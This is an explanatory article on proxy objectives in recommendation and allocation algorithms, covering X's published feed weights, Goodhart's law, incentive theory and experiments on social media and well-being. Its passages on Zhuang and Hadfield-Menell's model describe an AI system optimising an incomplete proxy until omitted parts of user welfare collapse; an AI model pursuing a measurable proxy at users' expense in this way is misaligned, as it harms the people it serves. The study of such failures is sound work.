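# Proxy objectives in recommendation and allocation algorithms, and how they diverge from user welfare

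## How recommendation and allocation algorithms use proxy objectives

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender, selects a few items from a large stock to show one person, and puts them in order. Recommenders choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube and the products on a shop's front page. An allocation algorithm divides something scarce among people who compete for it, such as the available drivers near a railway station, the advertising slot at the top of a page or the places in a care programme. Both search for the choice that makes some number as large or as small as possible. Ideally that number would measure how much good the system does, but server logs don't contain such a measure, so engineers substitute a number they can compute.

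A *proxy objective* is a measurable quantity that an algorithm maximises in place of the outcome that matters. On social media the usual proxy is *engagement*, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time and session length. For users, the outcome that matters is *user welfare*, which means how well off a person is as a result of using the system, though definitions of it differ. For the company, it may be revenue or growth. A proxy that tracks revenue closely can track welfare poorly, and much of the dispute over social media feeds is about how poorly engagement tracks welfare.

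### How a recommender builds a feed

X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code for its For You feed, the screen that opens with the app, along with documentation that describes the process step by step (X, 2026). Other large feeds probably work in much the same way. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined the 2023 version in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and found a standard design of the kind most major platforms use.

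When a user opens the feed, the system loads the user's recent activity and the list of accounts the user follows. It then collects candidate posts that might appear in the feed. A component named Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and another, Phoenix, finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. In Phoenix, one neural network converts the user's history into a list of numbers, and a second converts each post into a list of the same length. Phoenix retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, reports that a few thousand candidates enter the process.

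Next, a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, takes the user's history and a candidate post and estimates the probability of each action the user might take, such as liking, replying to, or reposting the post, opening the author's profile, muting the author, or reporting the post. X's documentation from May 2026 lists fifteen such actions. According to the blog post, the August code makes about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The network evaluates each post separately, so a post's probabilities don't depend on the other candidates. A short piece of ordinary code then combines the probabilities into one number, the *ranking score*.

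Each post is scored without regard to the rest of the feed, so a re-ranking stage follows. If one author has several posts among the candidates, the first keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score. A further step favours variety over a run of similar posts, which lowers the total score somewhat. Fifty posts remain. Checks for spam, violence and similar problems remove some of them, and 35 are shown, with advertisements in between. The system logs what it showed and how the user responded. These logs supply the history for the next request and the examples on which engineers train later versions of the model.

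A personalised recommender estimates probabilities separately for each user, then combines them by a rule common to all users. Because it estimates the chance that a particular user will like a particular post, a recipe for lamb stew can appear at the top of one feed and never appear in another. A newspaper's "most read" list, by contrast, ranks articles by the combined behaviour of all readers, so everyone gets the same list. On X, Phoenix bases its estimates on the last 128 posts a user engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*.

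### The weighted sum

That rule is usually a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of action)

A weight sets how much one kind of action counts relative to another. On a hypothetical platform with three actions, a like has weight 1, a comment 5 and a share 10, and two posts compete for the top of one user's feed.

| | Like | Comment | Share | Score with comment weight 5 | Score with comment weight 1 |
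| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Post B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Post A scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.30. Post B scores 0.08 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.43, so it ranks first. If the platform cuts the comment weight from 5 to 1, A drops to 0.26 and B to 0.23, so A ranks first. The order flips at a comment weight of 1.75. The user, the posts and the accuracy of the predictions stay the same throughout.

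A recommender can predict behaviour perfectly and still rank the wrong post first. More data and a bigger model make the predicted probabilities more accurate, but they don't determine the weights, which somebody at the company has to choose to reflect what the platform wants. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged.

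Companies can choose between sets of weights by *A/B test*, a randomised experiment that gives two versions of a product to different users and compares a metric. A company might give half of a sample the feed with comment weight 5 and the other half the feed with comment weight 1, then keep the version whose users spend more time on the app per day. Time on the app is also a proxy, so the company is still relying on a proxy when it chooses the weights.

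### The weights X has published

Narayanan noted that Twitter was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, when it released code on 31 March 2023. Twitter had to publish the formula's weights separately because it adjusted them so often that it stored them outside the code. After an early revision, the weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click through to a profile, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

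X then let the public code fall out of date for almost three years. It released a replacement built around Phoenix in January 2026 and an update in May, but the documentation gave the formula without the weights. X published the weights on 13 August 2026. *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, in Business Standard, cites a TechCrunch estimate that this release was 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main weights; the figure for viewing time comes from the blog post on the same code.

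| Predicted action | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Copy the link to the post | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share by the ordinary button | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Open an external link | 0.2 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
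| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the probability that one particular viewer will take an action, and the formula doesn't count what other people have done. Social Media Today misread the weights as points per action, which would mean that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code on 14 August to correct the mistake. Antipov relays X's explanation that the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of the probability of a like. Because reports are so rare, they need a large weight to affect the score much. For a viewer with a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 per cent chance of reporting it, the like term adds 0.025 to the score and the report term subtracts 0.0117.

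Conversely, a small weight can make a signal look less important than it is. A second of viewing adds only 0.004, but ten predicted seconds add 0.04, as much as an 8 per cent chance of a like, assuming the model does not rescale its forecasts before adding them up. Every post that a user scrolls past collects some viewing time, and most collect no like. In 2023 Narayanan was glad to find no sign of a viewing-time term in Twitter's formula, because he thought people cannot help staring at trashy content they would never choose to share. X has since moved further towards passive signals. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on users' feeds uncertain.

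The reply weight shows how a more deliberate action can also be a misleading proxy. X weighted replies 27 times as heavily as likes in 2023 and ten times as heavily in August 2026, though the comparison is rough because a different model now produces the probabilities. Weighting replies so heavily makes sense under *revealed preference*, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want, since someone who answers a post presumably found it worth the effort. But people also reply because they are furious. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (Stanford HAI, 2026) summarises a Stanford-led study, which concluded that X's feed treats outrage as interest.

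In a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged that the reply predictor was the largest source of ragebait in people's feeds and said that X had already acted on it. X kept predicted replies as a proxy but gave them more weight on posts by friends. Bier called this a "15x boost", but the released code adds a bonus of 15 to the base weight of 5, which only quadruples the reply term for original posts between people who follow each other. Provocative posts by strangers keep their old scores but have to compete with friends' posts whose scores have gone up.

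Even a full list of weights doesn't fully explain what people see. X withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so that spammers could not learn to evade them. A post's score also doesn't translate directly into audience size. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned that this did not necessarily mean two to four times the reach. The true effect could be smaller or larger, depending on how users respond to the feed and how the feed then changes in response. Only Twitter could measure that effect, by running experiments.

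### When the thing allotted is scarce

An allocation algorithm may begin as a recommender does, with candidates, predictions and a score, but it has to choose for everyone together, within a fixed supply. Unlike a post on X, which can be at the top of a million feeds at once, a driver can take only one fare at a time.

Suppose Ana and Ben request a car at the same moment and two drivers are free. The first driver is two minutes from Ana and three from Ben. The second is four minutes from Ana and ten from Ben. If the platform serves Ana first and sends her the nearest car, she waits two minutes and Ben waits ten, for a total of twelve. If it sends Ana the farther car, she waits four minutes and Ben waits three, for a total of seven. An algorithm that minimises total predicted waiting time will send Ana the farther car, so she waits two minutes longer and Ben waits seven minutes less. The proxy,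 minutes to pick-up, leaves out whether Ana had a train to catch and what each driver earns from the trip.

Platforms commonly rank bids for an advertising slot by multiplying the price an advertiser offers per click by the predicted probability that the user will click. A bid of $2 with a 1 per cent chance of a click is worth an expected 2 cents to the platform, while a bid of 50 cents with a 5 per cent chance is worth 2.5 cents, so the lower bid wins. The click is a proxy for the sale the advertiser hopes to make and, more loosely, for the user's interest in the product.

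A health system with 500 places in a care programme might use the predicted cost of each patient's treatment over the coming year as a proxy for need, and offer places to the patients with the highest predicted costs until none remain. Small errors in the score do fairly little harm in a feed, where a misplaced post wastes a few seconds, but in the care programme an equally small error near the cut-off gives one patient a place and leaves another without.

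### Why platforms use proxies

A model that learns from examples needs an outcome attached to each one. People generate many behavioural outcomes simply by using a service, and collecting them costs almost nothing. Their use of the service doesn't provide a similar measure of their welfare. For example, the log records that a user watched a video to the end, but not whether the user was glad afterwards.

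A feed's effects on welfare, such as leaving someone better informed or lonelier, may also take months to appear. By Social Media Today's figure, the average X user sees 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, or roughly 2,000 in three months, so it would be very hard to tell which posts helped or harmed them. A like is easier to use as a signal because it arrives within seconds and is tied to one post.

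Platforms sometimes ask people what they want. X's code reserves the twelfth slot in the feed for an occasional survey. But surveys interrupt people, many ignore them, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Language models can now interpret free text, which makes an easier way of asking practical. In October 2026, Meta introduced a Facebook feature that lets users describe in their own words what they would like more or less of, as WAM's *Meta introduces new feature to customise suggested Facebook content* (2026) reported. This feature collects *stated preference*, which is what people say they want when asked. Stated preference is still a proxy, since people can be wrong about what is good for them, but it doesn't depend on what they happened to tap.

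Companies also choose proxies for financial reasons. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that they tune their feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. Engagement is therefore a reasonable stand-in for an advertising business's revenue, at least from one quarter to the next. Over a longer period, a platform that wears its users out may lose them, which gives the company some stake in their welfare. The size of that stake depends on how quickly dissatisfied people leave, and a person whose friends and colleagues all use the same service may put up with it for years.

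## How a proxy metric separates from its target

Companies usually adopt a proxy because it has moved together with something they care about in past data. Central banks did the same in the early 1970s. To control inflation, each targeted whichever measure of the money supply had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* now usually means, more broadly, that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that version in 1997.

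In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a throwaway line based on limited observation. A 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, gives somewhat firmer evidence. It describes a comparison of developed economies in which the targeted measure of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones in every country, and suggests that people were responding to the target. Part of the original breakdown may have been due to chance, however. A central bank that picks the measure with the best record is partly selecting for luck, so some of the relationship would have faded even if nobody had reacted to the target.

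*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four processes that can produce the outcome the law describes: selection on noise, extreme values, broken causal links, and gaming by other people. In the paper's basic set-up, a decision-maker cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on it.

### Selection on noise

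Suppose a recommender gives each item a score equal to the item's true effect on welfare plus a random error:

score = welfare + noise

In a simple model, an item's score is the sum of its welfare and noise, which are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. Among items with the same score, welfare and noise then contribute equally on average, so an item's expected welfare is half its score, however high the score. Items that score 6 have an expected welfare of 3, and items that score 10 have an expected welfare of 5. More generally, the fraction is the variance of welfare divided by the sum of the two variances. If the noise has nine times the variance of welfare, expected welfare is a tenth of the score.

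The noise might arise because a video's first few hundred viewers happened to be fans of its presenter. Such lucky videos will be over-represented at the top of the feed, so the videos there will on average be worse than their scores indicate, though still better than those further down. As Manheim and Garrabrant point out, selecting on a noisy proxy raises the expected value of the goal, but by less than the proxy suggests.

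*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because one can "just use Bayes" by shrinking noisier scores further towards the average. This can change the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, suppose average welfare is 0. If a new video scores 4 but its noise has three times the variance of welfare, its expected welfare is 1. An older video that scores 3, with noise and welfare of equal variance, has an expected welfare of 1.5 and should rank first.

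All this depends on the noise rarely taking very large values. Suppose welfare is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores are exactly right, except that one video in a hundred has a misleading thumbnail that adds 10. A video that scores 3 is almost certainly very good, but one that scores 10 is almost certainly an average video with a misleading thumbnail, so its expected welfare is about zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal takes very large values. They distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the proxy too far is useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm, and the strong law is more likely to hold when large gaps are more common.

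The error may also depend on welfare, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) allows for this by dropping the assumption that the two are independent. For feeds, this dependence may matter more than the shape of the error's distribution. If posts that make people furious also collect the most replies, as with the ragebait that X's reply predictor promoted, then the items with the largest positive errors are disproportionately the bad ones. If the error has twice the standard deviation of welfare and a correlation of −0.75 with it, each extra point of score lowers expected welfare by a quarter of a point. Shrinking the scores doesn't help in this case, because the items ranked higher are worse on average.

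### Extreme values, broken causes and gaming

A proxy can also be accurate over the range in which engineers studied it and fail outside that range. Suppose that *t* hours a day on a video app give a user welfare of *t* − 0.2*t*². One hour is worth 0.8, and over that first hour the squared term is small enough that the curve is close to a straight line. Engineers who see only light users might extend the line and predict that five hours are worth 4. Five hours are actually worth zero, and six hours leave the user worse off than not using the app at all.

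Manheim and Garrabrant separate this kind of error from a real change of regime, where even a correct account of the observed range would mislead outside it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. On a video app, the change might come when viewing begins to cut into sleep. According to *Embedded Agency*, problems at extreme values are harder to anticipate than those caused by noise, because the system can work well for a long time and then behave very differently as it scales up, with little warning.

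Causal failures arise from what the platform does to raise the proxy. People who enjoy an app tend to open it often, so a company may treat daily visits as a sign of enjoyment. If it then sends more notifications, visits go up but enjoyment may not. Similarly, people with many friends on a platform may both comment more and like the platform more, but prompting a user with few friends there to comment doesn't give them more friends. This can happen even if the company read the original data correctly. As Manheim and Garrabrant note, building enough windmills in a windy place will slow the wind there, however good the original measurements were.

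In the remaining mechanism, people pursuing their own goals raise the proxy without serving the target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts that officials in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Similarly, on a feed that rewards comments, creators can ask everyone who loves their mother to write "yes". Creators who adapt to a ranking this way also change the posts available for it to rank.

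Goodhart later studied a version of this problem for prediction algorithms. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a model trained on honest data and then applied to people who can alter their inputs at a known cost. Standard methods for fitting the model then give biased predictions. For some kinds of cost, Hennessy and Goodhart show how to avoid the bias by accounting for the manipulation that each possible set of weights would provoke. A platform could try something similar, but it would need to know roughly what it costs a spammer to fake a reply, and language models have presumably made that much cheaper.

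### Paying for what can be measured

People who studied organisations worried about rewarding measurable work long before feeds existed. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated 1995), by the management scholar Steven Kerr, collects examples of organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. One insurance company judged the accuracy of its claims department by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained loudly, but overpaid customers mostly kept quiet. The staff soon had an informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!", because this reasonable-looking proxy for accuracy mostly missed overpayments.

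Kerr blames such schemes partly on managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards and partly on the fact that some work is more visible than other work. He also allows for hypocrisy: the people in charge may be getting what they want, whatever they say. A company that talks about users' wellbeing but rewards its engineers for time spent on the app may likewise be getting what it wants.

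Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that seemingly inconsistent rewards can be a sensible way to do so. Kerr's examples don't settle which are follies and which are compromises. Telling them apart requires some account of the best reward scheme.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes an employer who pays a worker to divide effort among several tasks but can measure only some of them. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for test scores may draw the teacher's effort away from encouraging those qualities.

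Suppose each extra unit of effort on tested skills reduces effort on untested ones by *k* units. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of tested effort works out as

bonus = value of tested effort − *k* × value of untested effort

with both values taken at the margin. If a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1 and *k* is 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5, half of what it would be if tests were all that mattered. If untested effort is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, and the school should in principle penalise good test results. A teacher could easily get round that by letting the scores drop, so the practical answer is to pay no bonus. On the other hand, if teaching one set of skills makes it easier to teach the other, *k* is negative and the bonus should be larger.

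They also prove that a flat wage can be best even when the measure is good. Suppose a client hires a builder to renovate a house. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. On a flat wage, the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are split between speed and care, so the client can simply ask for care. But if the client offers any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder does best by putting every hour into speed.

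This remedy relies on people being willing to do some useful work without a bonus, but a ranking model with no objective produces an arbitrary order. The closest equivalent to a flat wage is probably a *chronological feed*, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without using predicted engagement. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that restrictions can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure. X's rule that lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author works somewhat like this, since X can enforce it without knowing how much users value variety.

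### Leaving out something that matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system that optimizes a proxy for a person's welfare. The person's welfare rises with each of several attributes of the world, but the attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases. The person gives the system a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest. The system then improves the proxy step by step until no further improvement is possible.

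For example, a user spends two hours a day on a feed, with *a* hours on funny videos and *b* hours on news from friends, so *a* + *b* = 2. The user's welfare is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra minute of either adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only *a*.

| Hours of videos (the proxy) | Hours of friends' news | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
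| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

Maximising the proxy gives welfare of 1.41 instead of 2. A platform that started with half an hour of videos would see the proxy and welfare rise together at first, and might reasonably conclude that the proxy worked. Most of the welfare loss comes late, since losing the last six minutes of friends' news lowers welfare about four times as much as the half-hour change between the second and third rows.

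Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example of a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot total more than 100. If none can fall below zero, an even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, welfare rises, levels off and then falls, and it ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

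They first prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This need not be disastrous, since in the two-hour example the lowest value is zero and the user still gets 1.41. Their main theorem covers cases where omitted attributes can fall much further. For any level of welfare, however bad, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising the proxy will eventually push welfare to that level or below.

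Among all the possible states with at least a given level of welfare, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can still raise the proxy by taking a little from an omitted attribute and adding it to a counted one. Any state with a higher proxy score has less than the given level of welfare, so a system that optimises fully will end up below that level.

The argument works only if such a best state exists. The theorem therefore assumes that, for any level of welfare, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. A suitable form of diminishing returns guarantees this.

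A different welfare formula shows how much the floor on *b* matters. Suppose welfare is −e^(−*a*) − e^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* are general attributes that can go negative, as a person's savings or sleep can go into deficit. Their sum is still at most 2. An even split gives welfare of −0.74. Optimizing the proxy lowers welfare to −1.14 if *b* can fall to zero, to about −20 if it can fall to −3, and to about −148 if it can fall to −5.

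### When a proxy stays safe

The theorem assumes that the proxy is fixed, that the omitted attribute can fall a long way, and that the system keeps optimizing until the proxy can rise no further, so it does not show that proxies always fail. The general guarantee also requires the theorem's condition on welfare. If welfare in the two-hour example were *a* + *b*, any split would be worth 2, and optimizing for videos would do no harm. Users of a real feed can close the app, which limits the damage, though perhaps not by much if they act on impulses they later regret.

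A proxy is most reliable when the only way to raise it is to improve its target. A shop that ranks shoes by how often customers keep them can hardly raise that rate without recommending shoes that fit. This works only if returns are easy, because otherwise customers will keep bad shoes to avoid the trouble of returning them.

Optimising the proxy only weakly also helps. For example, a platform might use predicted engagement only to discard the worst tenth of candidates. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reports that several researchers have studied limits of this general kind as a safeguard. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy doesn't show where welfare peaks. In the two-hour example, it rises steadily through that point. More accurate predictions reduce the noise problem, but they may increase the risk of passing that peak, because they let the platform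 push the proxy further.

An omitted attribute is also harmless if the system doesn't change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when every omitted attribute stays fixed, a suitably built proxy rises only when welfare does. For example, a feed could reserve half its space for friends' posts and maximise engagement in the rest. But the designers would have to know which attributes to protect, and they may have omitted one because they never thought of it or couldn't measure it.

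Designers can also keep changing the proxy, at each stage counting the attributes that currently add most to welfare per unit of resource. In the two-hour example, they would count videos while *a* is below 1 and friends' news once *a* is above 1, which keeps welfare close to 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves welfare at every stage until the best omitted attribute adds as much to welfare at the margin as the counted ones. The proof assumes that the system moves slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy, and that it is efficient, meaning it never gives up an omitted attribute for no gain. Without the efficiency assumption, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. If the designers can also hold everything outside the current proxy fixed, and at each stage count only the most and least valuable attributes at the margin,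 the process converges on the best possible state.

Platforms can revise their proxies quickly, as Twitter did with its weights, but they must also know which attributes matter most to users at the moment, which is harder. Community wellbeing may well be one of those attributes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe it as extremely challenging to measure.

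## What user welfare means and how it is measured

The previous section's examples defined welfare with a formula, such as √*a* + √*b*, so the gap between a proxy and welfare could be calculated. There is no such formula for real users, and researchers disagree about what it should describe. Most of the disagreement is over which of five definitions to use. These definitions often lead to the same conclusion. For example, someone who enjoys a cookery video, would choose it again and eats better as a result is better off under all five. But they lead to different conclusions in many of the cases that make feeds controversial.

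### Five definitions

On the *satisfied choices* view, people are better off when they get more of what they choose. Economists measure this by *consumer surplus*, the value a person places on a product minus its price. Someone who values a month of a free app at $40 has a surplus of $40. This view relies on revealed preference, so a choice someone makes half asleep counts as much as any other.

Surveys of *stated preference* can cover things that no individual can choose, such as whether an app should exist. But respondents have nothing at stake when they answer, and their answers depend on how the questions are worded.

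*Preference on reflection* is what a person would choose if they had time to think and knew the relevant facts. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they usually approximate it with choices people make in advance, because someone setting tomorrow's time limit for an app is probably less tempted than someone who has the app open.

*Reported well-being* is how people say they feel, such as how happy, anxious or satisfied with their lives they are. It differs from stated preference, which is what people say they want.

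*Need* covers what people require to live reasonably well, such as sleep, safety, company and accurate information about their health. Someone other than the user has to decide what counts as a need. Care programmes usually aim to meet need, because a patient who has never heard of the programme may need a place more than a patient who asks for one.

Different definitions of user welfare lead to different conclusions about a user who scrolls for two hours and regrets it, a user who enjoys news stories that happen to be false, and a student who would pay to stay on an app but wishes that nobody used it.

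| | Regretful scroller | Reader of false news | Student who wishes the app away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfied choices | Better off | Better off | Better off |
| Stated preference | Worse off, if asked afterwards | Depends on the question | Depends on the question |
| Preference on reflection | Worse off | Worse off, if reflection includes learning the truth | Better off than if she quit alone, worse off than with no app |
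| Reported well-being | Depends on mood during and after | Better off until the false belief causes trouble | Could go either way |
| Need | Depends on what the scrolling displaced | Worse off, if the story concerns something like medicine | Depends on whether she can reach her friends another way |

If welfare means getting what one chooses, all three users are doing well, which is a good reason to doubt that choices are enough to define it. Stated preference also gives conflicting answers for the reader of false news, who would say that he wants more stories like these but no more false stories, even though these stories are false. Some of the harm may also fall on other people, if he votes based on what he reads or shares it, and no definition of his own welfare includes that harm.

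The scroller thinks he chose badly. The student also has a complaint, but she thinks she chose correctly, given that everyone she knows is on the app, and would do the same tomorrow.

### Putting a price on a free app

For a free app, researchers can estimate consumer surplus by asking what users would pay to keep it or what payment they would accept to give it up. In experiments with coffee mugs and similar goods, people typically ask about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, although in standard economic theory the two amounts should match.

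The gap between what people would pay for a service and what they would accept to give it up is far larger for social media. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes a 2018 pilot survey in which the median Facebook user would pay $1 a month to use the site but would want $59 a month to stop. Nearly half would pay nothing. In a larger national survey, the medians for current users were $5 and $99. An estimate of Facebook's consumer surplus could therefore change twentyfold depending on which of the two amounts the survey asks for.

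Sunstein suggests that some of the low answers are protests against a charge for something that has always been free. People may also regard social media as what he calls a "wasting time good", which they use willingly but consider worthless on reflection. When people have to pay, they may think about what else their money could buy, but forget to do so when someone offers to pay them. None of these explanations makes either figure a clean measure of welfare.

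Respondents also lose nothing by answering a hypothetical question carelessly, so economists make the answers binding. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) used a standard procedure to find the lowest payment for which a participant would leave an app for four weeks. Participants name an amount, and a computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is above that amount, a participant selected for the study leaves the app and receives the full offer. Someone whose true minimum is $50 gains nothing by naming a different amount. If they named $70, they would miss an offer of $60, and if they named $30, they might have to leave for $40.

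### Paying people to leave

Researchers who pay people to leave a platform can also ask them how they feel. The best-known experiment of this kind is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow. As Sunstein describes it, they recruited 2,743 Facebook users through advertisements. The median user wanted $100 to deactivate for a month, and about 61 per cent asked for less than $102. The researchers paid a random half of those 61 per cent to leave and kept the other half on Facebook for comparison.

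The people who left reported being happier, more satisfied with life, less anxious and less depressed. An overall index of well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. If well-being is normally distributed, that would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Those who left also knew less about politics at the end of the month.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment from the weeks before the 2020 American election, covering 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups therefore knew they were in a deactivation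 study, which makes it less likely that one reported feeling better simply because it thought the researchers expected that.

At the start and end of the study, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, on a five-point scale from never to all of the time. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The average effect across both platforms and all three questions was equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, so leaving Facebook had about 22 per cent of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15 per cent.

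The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result is significant on its own, but does not meet the study's threshold after correction for the 61 outcomes the researchers tested. Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation from another experiment.

How to interpret these numbers depends on what people did with the freed time. Phone records from some participants show that about three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and essentially all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The Instagram figure therefore estimates how Instagram compares with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and it provides little evidence of how Instagram compares with offline activities such as walking. Any measure of welfare needs an alternative to compare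 with. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) builds one into a simulated recommender of outings, which can withhold a suggestion that seems likely to fall too far short of the best available option once travel costs are included.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, which excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave the platform. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but not in how much people would miss the platform. Still, an experiment is a large improvement on a survey that compares heavy and light users. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates erred in unpredictable directions and some had the wrong sign.

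According to court filings described in Dawn (2025), Meta had also run a smaller study of its own in 2020, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Lawyers for American school districts suing Meta allege in the filings that the company then stopped the work and said internally that media coverage of Meta had tainted the findings. They also allege that staff privately told Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the company ended the study because its method was flawed.

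Meta's objection is plausible, because people who have read for years that Facebook makes them miserable may report feeling better after leaving simply because they expect to. Still, the direction of the result matches the published experiments, so Project Mercury adds little to the evidence that leaving improves mood. It matters more as evidence of what Meta knew and how it responded, though the available account of this comes largely from the company's opponents in court.

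### How much scrolling people would choose in advance

The regretful scroller uses the app more than he would have planned to. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured this excess use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers among about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time.

The researchers offered one randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. This group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less now evidently makes it easier to use them less later, so the apps are habit-forming.

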